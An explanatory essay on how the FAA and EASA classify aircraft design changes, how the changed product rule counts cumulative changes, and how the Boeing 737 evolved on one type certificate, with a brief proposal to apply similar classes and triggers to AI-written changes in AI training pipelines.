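# Minor, major and cumulative design changes in aircraft certification, and their use for AI-made training changes

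## How aircraft designs are approved and their changes classified

Aircraft certification is the process in which a government authority checks an aircraft design against published safety rules and approves it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the European Union. After approval, a manufacturer may sell the same basic aeroplane for decades while adding seats, fitting more powerful engines and replacing cockpit displays, and airlines and workshops make their own alterations. Both authorities therefore sort design changes into classes, which determine how much new evidence the applicant must produce, who may approve the change, and whether the altered aircraft must meet newer rules than the original did.

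### The type certificate and the rules behind it

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design. Its core is the type design, which Peri explained in *Shop Talk*, a question-and-answer column on the regulations, as the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration. The certificate also includes a data sheet and the limits within which crews must operate the aircraft. In Europe, it also includes "operational suitability data", according to EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, which contains the European rules on design changes and the agency's guidance on them. These data include the approved data on pilot and cabin crew training and the list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs.

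The FAA publishes its safety rules, called airworthiness standards, in numbered parts of the federal regulations: part 25 for large transport aeroplanes, part 23 for small ones, parts 27 and 29 for helicopters, part 33 for engines and part 35 for propellers. EASA's equivalents are called certification specifications. Both authorities revise these standards through numbered amendments. Amendment 25-102, for instance, strengthened part 25's requirements for protecting fuel tank structure against lightning.

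A design's certification basis is the list of safety rules it must meet, each at a stated version. *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (FAA, 2016) also counts special conditions (rules written for a novel feature that the existing standards do not cover), findings that another solution is equally safe, and exemptions as part of the basis. One basis can mix versions of the same rule. In a sample table the FAA provides for applicants, an airliner has section 25.1309, on equipment and systems, at Amendment 25-41, while the version in force at the date of the new application is Amendment 25-123. The parts of the aeroplane affected by the change move to 25-123, and the rest stays at 25-41.

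An applicant for a new type certificate must meet the standards in force on the day of application. Old designs can keep this certification basis because a later amendment does not by itself reopen the approval. An application is valid for five years for a transport aircraft and three years for any other, which limits the time between application and approval. When someone later changes the design, American law by default requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the latest standards, but exceptions allow many changes to meet an earlier version.

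The FAA's main reason for letting existing designs stay on older standards is experience in service. "It makes little sense to mandate changes to well understood designs", the agency wrote in 2016, merely to comply with new standards, if those designs have performed acceptably. It had two reservations. The authority may have written the new standard because of a deficiency in that design, or the service record may have no bearing on the hazard that the new standard addresses. The second reservation deserves more emphasis than the FAA gave it, because millions of safe flight hours are good evidence about the configuration that flew them but weaker evidence about a proposed new one.

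Some new requirements apply even to a design with an old certification basis. If the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which is an order to correct an unsafe condition, the certificate holder must submit design changes that remove the problem if the FAA asks for them. An applicant who changes a transport aeroplane must also meet the applicable provisions of part 26, on continued airworthiness, and cannot use the exceptions to avoid them.

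### Four classes of change

The table shows the levels of change, with examples. The example of a minor change comes from the FAA's 2009 draft circular, *Determining the Classification of a Change to Type Design*, in a copy that includes a trade association's proposed edits. The other three examples come from tables in the FAA's 2016 guidance. The FAA adopted these tables jointly with EASA and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities.

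| Class | Test | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | An alternate part physically identical to the original | Light approval route; existing certification basis |
| Major | Any change that is not minor | A first autopilot on a small aeroplane | Evidence of compliance needed; existing basis usually still serves |
| Significant | A major change that alters the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions used for certification | A longer fuselage on an airliner | Latest rules for the change and the areas it affects, with exceptions |
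| Substantial | So extensive that compliance needs a substantially complete new investigation | Four wing-mounted engines replaced by two | New type certificate |

The terms minor, major, significant and substantial come from three separate decisions, although they sound like one scale of size. Whether a change is minor or major determines how it is approved. Whether it is significant determines which version of the rules applies. A change can be major without being significant, as the autopilot is. The FAA regards it as a major change that probably leaves the aeroplane's configuration, construction and certification assumptions as they were. If a change is substantial, the old certificate can no longer cover the design.

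An affected area is a part or function that nobody redesigned but whose compliance a design change puts in question. For example, if a manufacturer inserts a new section of fuselage, the FAA treats the cabin interior as affected even if the furnishings stay the same, because a longer cabin changes how passengers get out in an emergency and what forces act on them in an emergency landing. A new fuel tank can likewise affect existing tanks that stay unchanged, because it changes how fuel moves through the system.

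Some of the boundaries are numerical. Under the FAA's tables, an increase of more than 10 per cent in a transport aeroplane's design weight or maximum take-off thrust is a significant change. For small aeroplanes, an increase of less than 5 per cent in maximum take-off weight is normally not significant. Other boundaries need judgement, above all whether the assumptions behind the original approval still hold. These assumptions are the evaluations and decisions on which the approval was based, covering the design methods, the flight envelope, the aircraft's role and, in some cases, the pilots' training. A touchscreen in the cockpit typically does not invalidate them, but voice-activated controls probably would. The model name does not affect the classification, because the FAA treats names as a business decision and acknowledges that very different aircraft share one.

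The FAA considers a design change substantial if most of the existing evidence does not apply to the changed product, so that engineers cannot argue from similarity to its predecessor. The applicant then needs a new certificate. One extensive change can have this effect, and so can a series of smaller ones.

### The American test and approval routes

Section 21.93 of the federal regulations, as published in the continuously updated eCFR under *Changes to Type Certificates*, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, which is a cautious default, but the regulation does not quantify "appreciable".

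Section 21.95 allows a minor change to be approved, under a method acceptable to the FAA, before the applicant submits any supporting data. For a major change, section 21.97 requires the applicant to submit the descriptive and supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied.

Which certificate records a major change depends on who applies. Under section 21.113, reprinted alongside the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the holder of the original type certificate may either amend it or apply for a supplemental type certificate, a separate approval for the change alone. Anyone else, such as a workshop that wants to convert another company's passenger jets into freighters, must apply for a supplemental type certificate.

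In its 2009 draft, the FAA tried to give "appreciable" a practical meaning. The draft contains a form of change impact analysis, which documents what a change affects and what must be checked again. The applicant first describes the system's function, connections with other systems and physical installation, before and after the change. The applicant then lists the differences and looks for hazards that each could create, alone or in combination with another difference. Finally, the applicant rates the severity of those hazards, and their effect on the airworthiness of the whole product decides the class of the change. The draft acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience.

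In *New proposed standards for distinguishing major minor changes in type design* (2009), MARPA objected that the FAA's draft advisory circular would require applicants to classify every change and presented this as an existing duty, though section 21.93 contains no such duty. MARPA is the trade association for makers of modification and replacement parts and had an interest in avoiding the paperwork, but its literal reading looks right. The regulation sets out two classes and does not say who must sort changes into them. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reported that the FAA was rewriting the draft by April 2010, and that MARPA had complained that the text seemed to add uncertainty to the question it was meant to resolve.

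### The European test and where it differs

For EASA, every change to a type certificate is either minor or major under point 21.A.91. In its guidance, EASA interprets this as a requirement to classify all changes. It asks applicants to record their reasons and to consult the agency when in doubt.

The European definition of a minor change begins with almost the same words as the American one, but also requires that the change have no appreciable effect on operational suitability data or on the product's environmental characteristics. The FAA labels environmental effects separately. A change that may make certain aircraft noisier is an "acoustical change" as well as being minor or major, and there are similar labels for emissions and fuel efficiency. A modification whose only effect was to raise an aeroplane's certified noise level could therefore be minor in the United States, with an acoustical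 label, and major in Europe.

EASA also has adopted guidance on "appreciable effect", of the kind that the FAA was drafting in 2009. It treats a change as major if one or more of these conditions holds, and adds that the list is not complete:

- the change requires an adjustment of the certification basis, beyond a voluntary move to later specifications;
- the applicant relies on a new interpretation of the specifications that EASA has neither published nor agreed to;
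- the applicant shows compliance by methods that EASA has not previously accepted for that kind of change;
- the change calls for considerable new evidence and considerable re-evaluation of the original evidence;
- the change alters the airworthiness limitations or the operating limitations;
- an airworthiness directive makes the change mandatory, or the change brings a directive to an end;
- the change introduces or affects a function whose failure would have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

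The first four conditions concern how a change is shown to be safe, not the hardware itself. A physically modest alteration can therefore be a major change if the only way to show that it is safe is a method of analysis that EASA has never accepted for that purpose. EASA's examples of major changes include large alterations, such as cutting a hole in the fuselage for a cargo door. They also include adjusting the gains in a flight control system (the numbers that set how strongly the controls respond) where this adversely affects the aircraft's handling, even though the adjustment may be an edit to a few values in a file.

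If a strict reading of the conditions makes a change major, the applicant may ask EASA to reclassify it as minor, and EASA can take responsibility for doing so. If EASA later issues an airworthiness directive that mandates a change previously classified as minor, it keeps the right to review and reclassify that change.

EASA's approval routes resemble the American ones. Under 21.A.95, a minor change must comply with the certification basis already recorded in the type certificate. The applicant may choose later specifications but normally doesn't need to. Under 21.A.97, a major change must comply with the basis that EASA sets under 21.A.101, whose test for a significant change matches the American one nearly word for word. Anyone may apply for a minor change, but only the certificate holder may apply for a major change to the type certificate itself, and others need a supplemental type certificate.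 Point 21.A.19 requires a new type certificate if EASA finds the change in design, power, thrust or mass so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation of compliance. The UK CAA's *21.A.19 Changes requiring a new type-certificate* sets the same test, with the CAA making the finding.

Europe also has a category below minor, the "standard change", which needs no approval. It is limited to aeroplanes of up to 5,700 kg and some other light aircraft, and it must follow design data published by EASA and not conflict with the certificate holder's own data.

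### Who classifies, and what the authority sees

The applicant makes the first classification almost everywhere. Under the FAA's 2009 draft, the applicant would classify a change as minor or major, and an FAA office would review the choice. The applicant also proposes whether a change is significant, but the FAA makes the decision and records it in the papers that open the certification project.

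In such sentences, however, "the FAA" can include qualified people outside the agency, because American law allows it to delegate certification work to them. With large manufacturers, it does so mainly through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, in which a unit of the manufacturer's own employees makes findings on the FAA's behalf. The agency addressed its 2016 guidance to both applicants and "delegated organizations".

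Europe reaches a similar result by a different legal route. EASA approves a company as a design organisation, and the company can then make certain decisions in the agency's place. The British text of the rule, in the UK CAA's *21.A.263 Privileges*, entitles the holder to classify changes as major or minor and to approve the minor ones, within the scope of its approval and under its agreed procedures. EASA treats classifying and approving as separate privileges, and a company needs both, for the technical areas concerned, before it can process a minor change alone. Under the eligibility rule in EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, a company can seek approval to obtain these privileges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended the approval privilege to certain major changes, in light of experience with the existing privileges and to reduce the administrative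 burden.

There is a decent case for letting companies classify their own design changes. Their engineers know the design better than any inspector, and an authority that examined every small change would have little time left for the important ones. But the people who choose the class work for the company that bears the resulting testing and delay, which gives them a reason to choose the less demanding class. How well the system works depends largely on what the authority can see afterwards.

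The authority sees very little of the data behind minor changes unless it asks. In Europe, a design organisation that approves its own minor changes must produce the supporting data and the statement of compliance, but it keeps them on file and gives them to EASA only on request, during the agency's continuing surveillance of the company. EASA expects these files to be as detailed as the ones it would have received if it had approved the changes itself. This lets it check them later, but it still checks only a sample. In the United States, section 21.95 allows a minor change to be approved before the FAA has received any data. So the authority mostly supervises the method and the organisation, and only occasionally the individual change.

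Both authorities also automatically treat a minor change as not significant, so once a company has classified a change as minor, nobody asks whether the aircraft should move to newer rules. The changed product rule of 2000 requires applicants to assess earlier changes together with the new one, but only when somebody proposes a major change. A series of minor changes with no major one among them therefore does not trigger this assessment. How much this matters for aircraft is debatable, since each of those changes, if classified correctly, had no appreciable effect on airworthiness. It matters more where small effects are hard to measure individually.

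A training pipeline is the data, code, objectives, settings and checks that produce an AI model, and AI systems now write some of the changes to it. A developer can defend the use of the resulting model with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Any one change to the pipeline may leave that argument intact or slightly weaken one of its premises, but after a few hundred changes the argument may describe a model that the pipeline no longer produces. Classes and triggers like those used in aviation might be able to govern many small changes made by AI systems. Someone would sort each change by its effect, trace what else it affects, and carry out a full reassessment once the total difference had grown too large.

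## The changed product rule of 2000 and how it adds up earlier changes

Under the changed product rule, in place in the United States since 2000, small changes to an aircraft can add up until the manufacturer has to meet newer safety standards. The rule consists of two sections of the federal regulations. Section 21.101 covers which version of the rules applies to a change, and section 21.19 covers when a change needs a new type certificate. The rule usually requires reassessing only part of the aircraft, and rarely all of it. For example, a manufacturer that has raised an aeroplane's weight several times must at some point show that the structure carrying that weight meets current standards. How soon that happens depends on which earlier changes the manufacturer has to count, and from what starting point.

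### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to fit a different engine to an approved aeroplane had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards then in force. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), the notice proposing the new rule, this was no great burden because the standards hardly changed from year to year. When technology began to advance quickly, the standards changed quickly too. The gap between old and new requirements could then deter a manufacturer from making any change, even one that would have made the aircraft safer. The FAA's predecessor therefore began to require a new certificate only for extensive changes.

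For less extensive changes, the version of section 21.101 in force in 1997 let the applicant choose between the rules already recorded in the type certificate and the current ones. The FAA could insist on later rules only if the old ones did not adequately cover some new feature, and then only to reach the level of safety that the old rules had set.

This suited manufacturers, because a completely new design had become enormously expensive. They kept old designs in production for decades and altered them repeatedly, as Boeing did with the 737, the best-known case. Even when each version differed little from the one before, the latest differed considerably from the original. The final rule, published in June 2000 as the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), mentions aeroplanes then in production that had evolved from models approved 25 years earlier. The FAA did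 not call these aeroplanes unsafe. It said they had features that in practice met the intent of most current standards, but that the regulations did not require anyone to demonstrate this.

The authorities had tried fixed limits before, with mixed results. In the early 1950s somebody converted a popular single-engined light aeroplane into a twin and had it approved as an amendment to the original certificate. The second engine made the aeroplane much more complicated and greatly affected its handling, so the agency ruled that any change in the number of engines needed a new certificate. By 1997 the FAA had issued "a large number of exemptions" from that rule. Section 21.19 now contains only the general test for a substantial change, and the guidance gives changes in the number of engines as examples.

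Competition, as well as safety, was a motive for reform. Manufacturers of new designs had to meet the latest standards while competitors sold altered versions of old designs, and a growing number of people abroad thought this unfair. In 1989 a task force of aviation authorities, manufacturers, airlines and pilots began work on a common approach, and the 1997 proposal largely followed its recommendations. When Fairchild, an aircraft manufacturer, objected that the real problem was trade, not safety, the FAA conceded that concern about competition had helped start the process but said that it had justified the rule on safety grounds. The rule aimed to make the result about as safe as a comparable new design "when an essentially new product is developed through a series of changes".

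The FAA received over 90 comments, and more than half concerned small aircraft and supplemental type certificates. Firms that modify other companies' aircraft complained that makers of large transport aeroplanes and their regulators had drafted the rule without them, and that it would most burden those who modified the oldest aircraft. The FAA kept supplemental certificates within the rule because otherwise a manufacturer could have used one to avoid the later standards. It simplified the procedure for aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds and for helicopters of up to 3,000 pounds without turbine engines. Applicants changing these aircraft may start from the existing certification basis, but the FAA can require a later rule if it finds the change significant in a particular area.

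Another commenter predicted that the cost of certification would stop manufacturers from changing existing designs, and so stop safety improvements too. The FAA disagreed but offered little evidence. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority worried instead that the FAA was moving towards accepting more change before it required a new certificate, and it wanted a positive limit on how far a manufacturer could go. Both concerns have lasted, because a rule strict enough to satisfy the British authority would also give manufacturers more reason to leave a design alone.

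The rule became mandatory for transport aeroplanes in December 2001 and for most other products a year later.

### From the latest rules to the exceptions

The most important change from the old system was to move the burden of proof from the FAA to the applicant. Before 2000, the FAA could require newer rules only after showing that those in the existing certificate were inadequate. Now the latest rules apply by default, and an applicant who wants to use earlier ones must show that an exception applies. The purpose is to bring the latest requirements into the certification basis "to the greatest extent practicable" (FAA, *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter*, 2026).

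Amendments in 2012 and 2013 narrowed the applicant's duty to show compliance from the changed product to the change and the areas it affects. The practical difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because the FAA had already said in 2000 that applicants did not have to prove again any part of the design for which the original evidence was still valid.

The FAA's 2016 guidance, which the agency still listed as active in 2026, sets out an eight-step procedure for applying the regulation. Applicants may use another method, but if they use this one they must follow all of it.

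In steps 1 to 3, the applicant identifies the baseline product, the approved configuration it proposes to change, and describes the change along with any earlier changes that have to be counted. It then checks that the change is not substantial, since this procedure doesn't cover substantial changes. After that, the applicant needs to continue with classification only if it wants to use older rules for the change or anything it affects.

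In step 4, the applicant groups changes that depend on each other. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer lengthens the fuselage to carry more passengers. This makes the aeroplane heavier, so it may need more thrust. These three changes form one group because they serve the same purpose and depend on each other. New cockpit displays installed at the same time form a separate group because carrying more passengers doesn't require them. The FAA then judges each group separately, so a project can contain one significant change and several that are not.

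**Step 5: testing for significance.** A group of changes is automatically significant if it meets any of the three tests at the level of the whole product. Replacing a conventional tail with a T-tail changes the general configuration, and replacing metal with composite material in the primary structure changes the principles of construction. Pressurising an unpressurised cabin, or operating a landplane from water, invalidates the assumptions used for certification.

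If a small aeroplane's tailwheel is replaced with a nosewheel, the FAA considers its general configuration changed, even though its principles of construction and certification assumptions probably still hold. Many other changes meet more than one of these tests. The FAA also specifies that an important later version of a rule doesn't by itself make a change significant, so the classification depends on what changed in the aircraft.

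**Step 6: finding the affected areas.** If the change is significant, the latest rules apply to it and to every area it affects. The FAA counts an area as affected if it needs a new finding of compliance, whichever version of the rule applies. These areas can be quite small. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by a committee made up mainly of manufacturers and modification companies, gives an example in which engineers add winglets to an airliner and alter the slats on the front of the wing. They change the mounting of the electric actuator that moves a slat but leave its electrical parts alone, so the actuator needs a new finding of compliance with the structural rules but not the electrical ones. The main structural box inside the wing is strong enough to stay unaltered, but it still counts as affected because it now carries higher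 loads.

**Step 7: claiming exceptions.** The applicant may keep an earlier version of a rule in four situations, although never one older than the existing certification basis:

| Exception | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Not significant | The group of changes meets none of the three tests |
| Not affected | The change has no physical or functional effect on the area |
| No material gain in safety | The existing design, or its record in service, already gives a level of safety comparable to that of the latest rule |
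| Impractical | Compliance would improve safety, but the extra cost is out of proportion to the improvement |

The last two exceptions apply to significant changes, and they leave considerable room for judgement. For example, an applicant that adds winglets may also add a few new fasteners in a wing fuel tank. The latest rule requires structural protection against lightning, but the applicant may instead fit fasteners with sealed caps, which exceed the old rule but do not meet the new one, and argue that full compliance would not materially improve safety. The seats and overhead lockers in a short fuselage extension can also stay under the older rules if they are the same as those in the rest of the cabin.

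To claim the exception for impractical requirements, the applicant weighs the cost of complying against the gain in safety. Neither the cost of changing drawings and paperwork nor the size of the company counts as a reason for an exception. In a review of transport aeroplane projects, the FAA found cases in which an applicant with an exception had nearly complied with the latest rule anyway, and full compliance would have cost a great deal for very little extra safety. This is somewhat reassuring, but the FAA was describing only "certain cases" among its own decisions.

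An exception can also limit later design changes. If the FAA grants one because of a particular design feature, that feature becomes part of the aircraft's certification basis, usually through an entry on the type certificate data sheet. The committee cites the Boeing 787-9 and 787-10, whose data sheet entry on landing performance depends on an enhanced stall protection system that nobody may later disable or modify.

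Finally, in step 8, the FAA checks that the proposed rules are adequate, even for a change that is not significant. For example, if an applicant installs a flight-critical electronic air data display in an airliner whose old certification basis has no requirements on lightning or strong radio fields, the FAA will require the later rules on both. This check prevents the worst results of keeping old standards by filling gaps in the rules, but it does not address the gradual growth of a design.

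### Counting earlier changes

If each change were judged alone, a manufacturer could avoid a finding of significance by splitting one large change into several small ones. The FAA therefore judges significance "in the context of all previous relevant design changes". Its formal definition also includes "all related revisions to the applicable regulations", which seems to conflict with the instruction that a later version of a rule can't make a change significant. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the committee found "considered in the context of" confusing. It proposed requiring an assessment that accounts for all previous relevant changes to the baseline product, and dropping the reference to revised regulations.

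The 2016 guidance treats earlier changes as "relevant" if their effects accumulate, as with repeated increases in weight or thrust or successive extensions of the fuselage. In the FAA's example, an applicant proposes a weight increase of 5 per cent for an aircraft that has already had increases of 4 and 3 per cent under its old certification basis. The applicant must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12 per cent.

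The committee's 2024 report gives a more informative example, because it includes an unrelated change in the middle. The original model is M0A. The first derivative, M1, has a longer fuselage with one more row of seats and a 9 per cent higher maximum take-off weight. The second, M1A, has new cockpit displays. The third, M1A1, has a further 10 per cent increase in weight. The certification basis does not change at M1 or M1A.

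| Version | Change | Weight increase over previous version | Weight increase to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Longer fuselage, one more row of seats | 9% | 9% |
| M1A | New cockpit displays | None | None |
| M1A1 | Further weight increase | 10% | 19% |

The applicant proposes to modify M1A, so M1A is the baseline product. But the loads, structure and handling still fall under the rules that applied to M0A, so the FAA must compare those areas with M0A and judge an increase of 19 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent increase over M1A. The new displays do not affect this comparison because they belong to another area of the aircraft.

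The committee calls 10 per cent the historical dividing line between significant and non-significant changes, which matches the limit on weight in the FAA's tables. Neither 9 nor 10 per cent exceeds that figure, so each step in the example would be non-significant if the FAA looked at it alone. Together they are almost twice the threshold. The committee does not say that the combined change would be significant, and some of its members might argue that it need not be. Elsewhere in the report, the committee proposes a definition under which a weight increase leaves the certification assumptions valid as long as engineers can reuse the existing methods of showing compliance.

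The committee reached 19 per cent by adding the two percentages, which is correct only if both refer to the weight of the original model. If M0A has a maximum take-off weight of 100 tonnes, the limit after the first step is 109 tonnes. If the second increase is 10 per cent of that, the new limit is 119.9 tonnes, an increase of 19.9 per cent. Compounding the percentages in the FAA's own example likewise gives 12.5 per cent, while the FAA states an "approximate 12 percent".

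The decision would be the same in either case, but the choice between adding and compounding can matter near the threshold or over many steps. Three increases of 3.3 per cent add up to 9.9 per cent, just under the limit, but compound to 10.2 per cent, just over it. Ten increases of 3 per cent add up to 30 per cent but compound to 34 per cent. The simplest remedy is to compare the proposed weight directly with the starting weight. This works only for a quantity measured at both points, which is easy with weight and harder with something like a pilot's workload.

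The FAA has a separate provision for changes that a manufacturer plans as a series. An applicant who intends to reach a result in several stages should tell the FAA at the first application and describe their combined effect. The FAA then classifies the whole plan. If it later discovers that an application belongs to a sequence, it reconsiders its earlier decision on significance. This prevents the most obvious form of evasion, but it depends on the applicant's intentions, and a company that honestly makes one decision at a time has no plan to disclose. Counting previous changes covers both cases, so it is the more robust protection.

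### Where the count starts again

The FAA counts only the increases since it last upgraded the rules that apply to the area in question. If the manufacturer in the committee's example had brought the loads and structure up to the latest standards at M1, the increase to assess at M1A1 would have been 10 per cent, which does not exceed the threshold.

An applicant can trigger a restart voluntarily by choosing the latest rules for a change, even one that would not have been significant. This sets the new basis for future related changes in the same area. It gives manufacturers a sensible incentive to modernise part of a design, since they gain room to develop it further. It also means that an aeroplane can gain 10 per cent in weight, adopt the latest structural rules and repeat the process. After three rounds it would be 33 per cent heavier than the original without ever having crossed the threshold.

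This is less of a loophole than it may appear, because the count exists to determine when old rules have become unsuitable, and in this case the manufacturer would have shown three times that the structure met the standards of the day. The count doesn't measure how much the aircraft has changed in total from the original. Section 21.19 covers that question, but according to the committee, applicants have generally compared each proposal with the baseline product there too.

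Changes are counted by area, and different rules can apply to the same area, so one aircraft can have several starting points at once. The FAA illustrates this with three models, the X-100, X-200 and X-300, each derived from the one before. An applicant wants to change the X-300. Most of the rules that apply to it have advanced since the X-100, but the rule on damage tolerance, which concerns how structure behaves once it has cracks or other damage, is still at the X-100 version because the FAA granted an exception for the X-200. For damage tolerance, the applicant must therefore examine the combined effect of both earlier redesigns, even if it may start from a much later point for other rules.

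The committee would restart the count in more cases than the FAA would. The committee would restart it at either the last significant change to the affected area or the last upgrade of its rules, while the FAA would restart it only at the upgrade. The two usually coincide, because a significant change normally brings the latest rules with it, but not when the FAA grants an exception, as it did for the X-200. If the X-200 redesign was a significant change to the structure, the committee's wording would let the applicant start the count there, even though the old damage tolerance rule still applied. Under the FAA's wording, the count goes back to the X-100. The FAA's version fits the purpose of the rule better, because the old standard is the reason for counting, and an exception leaves that standard in place.

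An upgrade is not always permanent either. Under the 2016 guidance, the certification basis of an installation belongs to that installation, so it can disappear when somebody removes the equipment. The FAA gives the example of an airliner built before October 2009 and delivered without an interior, whose certification basis does not include the modern rule on seats that withstand the forces of a crash. A firm installs an interior and elects to meet that rule. Later a different kind of operator buys the aircraft and has a new interior fitted, which does not have to meet the rule. This follows from each change having its own legal basis, but it means that an area already brought up to date can return to an older standard.

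The number of earlier changes to an area also depends on how the applicant defines its boundaries. Few will have touched an area limited to one bracket and its attachments, but many will have touched the wing's structure as a whole. The FAA tries to limit this freedom by asking for all the physical and functional effects of a change. Most weight increases affect so much of an aeroplane that a narrow definition would look absurd, but the boundaries are less obvious for software or cockpit design.

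### Minor changes and the assumption of no effect

The procedure leaves out minor changes, as do the FAA committee's proposals for identifying substantial changes. The committee says minor changes will not affect the criteria because they can have no appreciable effect.

The flaw in this argument is that an effect too small to matter is still not zero. A hundred changes might each alter some property of the aircraft by 0.1 per cent, which nobody would call appreciable. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 10 per cent, or 10.5 per cent with compounding. If each is as likely to raise the property as to lower it, the effects mostly cancel and the typical total is about 1 per cent. So the assumption is safe when small changes are random, but not when something drives them in one direction.

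Small changes to an aircraft's weight clearly do add up in one direction, because operators keep adding equipment. But the assumption also works best for weight. The maximum take-off weight is a limit in the certificate, and a change that raises it is not minor under either the European or the American definition. A hundred small additions of equipment therefore reduce the load that the aircraft can carry but leave the limit unchanged. Thrust ratings and approved speeds work similarly, since they are also declared figures.

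The assumption is weaker for properties that have no such figure. No certificate states how many alerts a crew can handle at once, or how far one system may come to depend on data from another. In its recommendations on affected areas, the committee warns that a change to a single item can require an assessment of crew alerting, human factors or system safety for the whole aircraft. It does not explain why this concern would not apply to changes classified as minor. A person classifying a change carefully would catch some of these cases, because they should consider its effects on the whole product. But they compare the aircraft before and after one change, so they would miss a gradual increase in the crew's workload over many changes.

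Structural margins raise a similar difficulty. In the winglet example, the wing box needs no reinforcement because it has strength to spare. Each change that uses some of that spare strength leaves less for the next. As long as some remains, an applicant can truthfully say at each step that the structure is strong enough. A record of the remaining margin would therefore be more useful than a list of past changes.

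It is less clear whether earlier minor changes count once an applicant proposes a major one. The FAA tells applicants to consider "all previous relevant design changes" and defines relevance by whether effects accumulate, with no minimum size. Read literally, this includes minor changes with effects in the same direction. In practice, an applicant would have to search its own files for them, and the committee's assumption gives it a reason not to. For aircraft, I expect the resulting error to be small for weight, thrust and dimensions, and of uncertain size for software and human factors.

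### When several firms modify one aircraft

Earlier changes are harder to add up when different companies made them. An airliner may leave the factory under the manufacturer's type certificate and later receive new displays from one firm, a satellite antenna from another and a modified cabin from a third, each under its own supplemental type certificate.

If each modification can be installed without the others, the FAA's committee regards their certificates as independent. The certification basis of one does not depend on the rest, so no firm has to add the others' changes to its own. The installer, usually a workshop, must check that the modifications work together on the particular aircraft, but nobody has to ask whether the combined changes would have been significant if a single applicant had proposed them all.

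The applicant's choice of baseline contributes to this gap. Under the FAA's guidance, the baseline may be the aircraft as originally approved or the aircraft with an approved supplemental certificate already incorporated. Earlier modifications count only if the applicant starts from the modified configuration, even if most of the aircraft that will receive its product have already been modified.

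The gap can persist even when the manufacturer later adopts the modifications as part of its own design. The FAA requires an evaluation under section 21.101 only if the modifications were not designed to go together and combining them requires a further major change. If they fit together without one, the FAA adds any later rules from the supplemental certificates to the certification basis and does not evaluate the combination. Compatible modifications can therefore go unevaluated even if together they produce a very different aircraft.

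The treatment is stricter for certificates that depend on each other. If a modification can be installed only in combination with another, the applicants must have the combination evaluated as one change, both for significance and for whether it needs a new type certificate. The committee explicitly rejects assessing the parts one by one to make the change look smaller. This corresponds to the grouping of related changes in step 4, and it prevents a firm from dividing one project among several certificates.

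There are good reasons not to extend the same treatment to independent certificates. Ten optional modifications can produce 1,024 combinations, including the unmodified aircraft, and no small firm could test them all, though many would never occur. The holder of one certificate also can't control what other firms sell afterwards. It would be more realistic to check each individual aircraft, where the installer can see which modifications are present, but the installer would then need to know how each had affected loads, handling and the crew's work.

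That information is often hard to find. When the rule was new, the FAA acknowledged that airlines and independent modification companies would need data to determine whether a change was significant. Almost 25 years later, its committee reported that authorities did not consistently record affected areas on type certificate data sheets. An outside firm can therefore read the list of rules that apply to an aircraft without learning which parts of the aircraft moved to a newer version of the rules, or when. The firm needs both facts to know where to start its count of earlier changes. The committee recommended listing every affected area with the rules that apply to it, but left open how much of that detail to make public.

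## The Boeing 737, from the first model to the MAX

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in December 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX 8 by amending the same type certificate. Two MAX 8s then crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Reviewers asked whether the changed product rule had allowed too much change to an old design. They found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, which suggests that safety problems can be missed even when the rule is applied correctly.

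### Fourteen models on one certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737-100 on 15 December 1967, according to its *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005). After the MAX crashes, the US Secretary of Transportation appointed a Special Committee of five aviation safety experts to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. In their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), they counted 13 amendments to the certificate since the first approval, one for each new model, and sorted the models into four families.

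| Family | Models and years of approval | Years since the first approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 737-100 and -200 (1967), -200C (1968) | 0 to 1 |
| Classic | 737-300 (1984), -400 (1988), -500 (1990) | 17 to 22 |
| Next Generation | 737-700 (1997), -800 and -600 (1998), -700C (2000), -900 (2001), -900ER (2007) | 30 to 39 |
| MAX | 737 MAX 8 (2017), MAX 9 (2018) | 49 to 50 |

Each of the three later families brought a new engine, less noise, more range and better fuel efficiency. The European data sheet (EASA, 2025) also includes the 737-8200, a MAX model that the FAA had not yet certified when the special committee reported.

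The special committee did not find 13 amendments unusual, since Airbus's certificate for the A319, A320 and A321 had 43. But the number of amendments is a poor measure of accumulated change. Many of Airbus's entries are new engine versions of an existing model, and the committee marks only a few as significant changes in its appendix, such as new wingtips and the re-engined A320neo. A manufacturer could also make a very large change in a single amendment.

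Growth in a declared figure is more informative, and the first 737 model already provides an example. The FAA data sheet lists several versions of the 737-100's Pratt & Whitney engine, with these take-off thrusts:

| Engine version | Take-off thrust per engine | Increase over previous version | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| JT8D-7 | 14,000 lb | None | None |
| JT8D-9 | 14,500 lb | 3.6% | 3.6% |
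| JT8D-15 | 15,500 lb | 6.9% | 10.7% |

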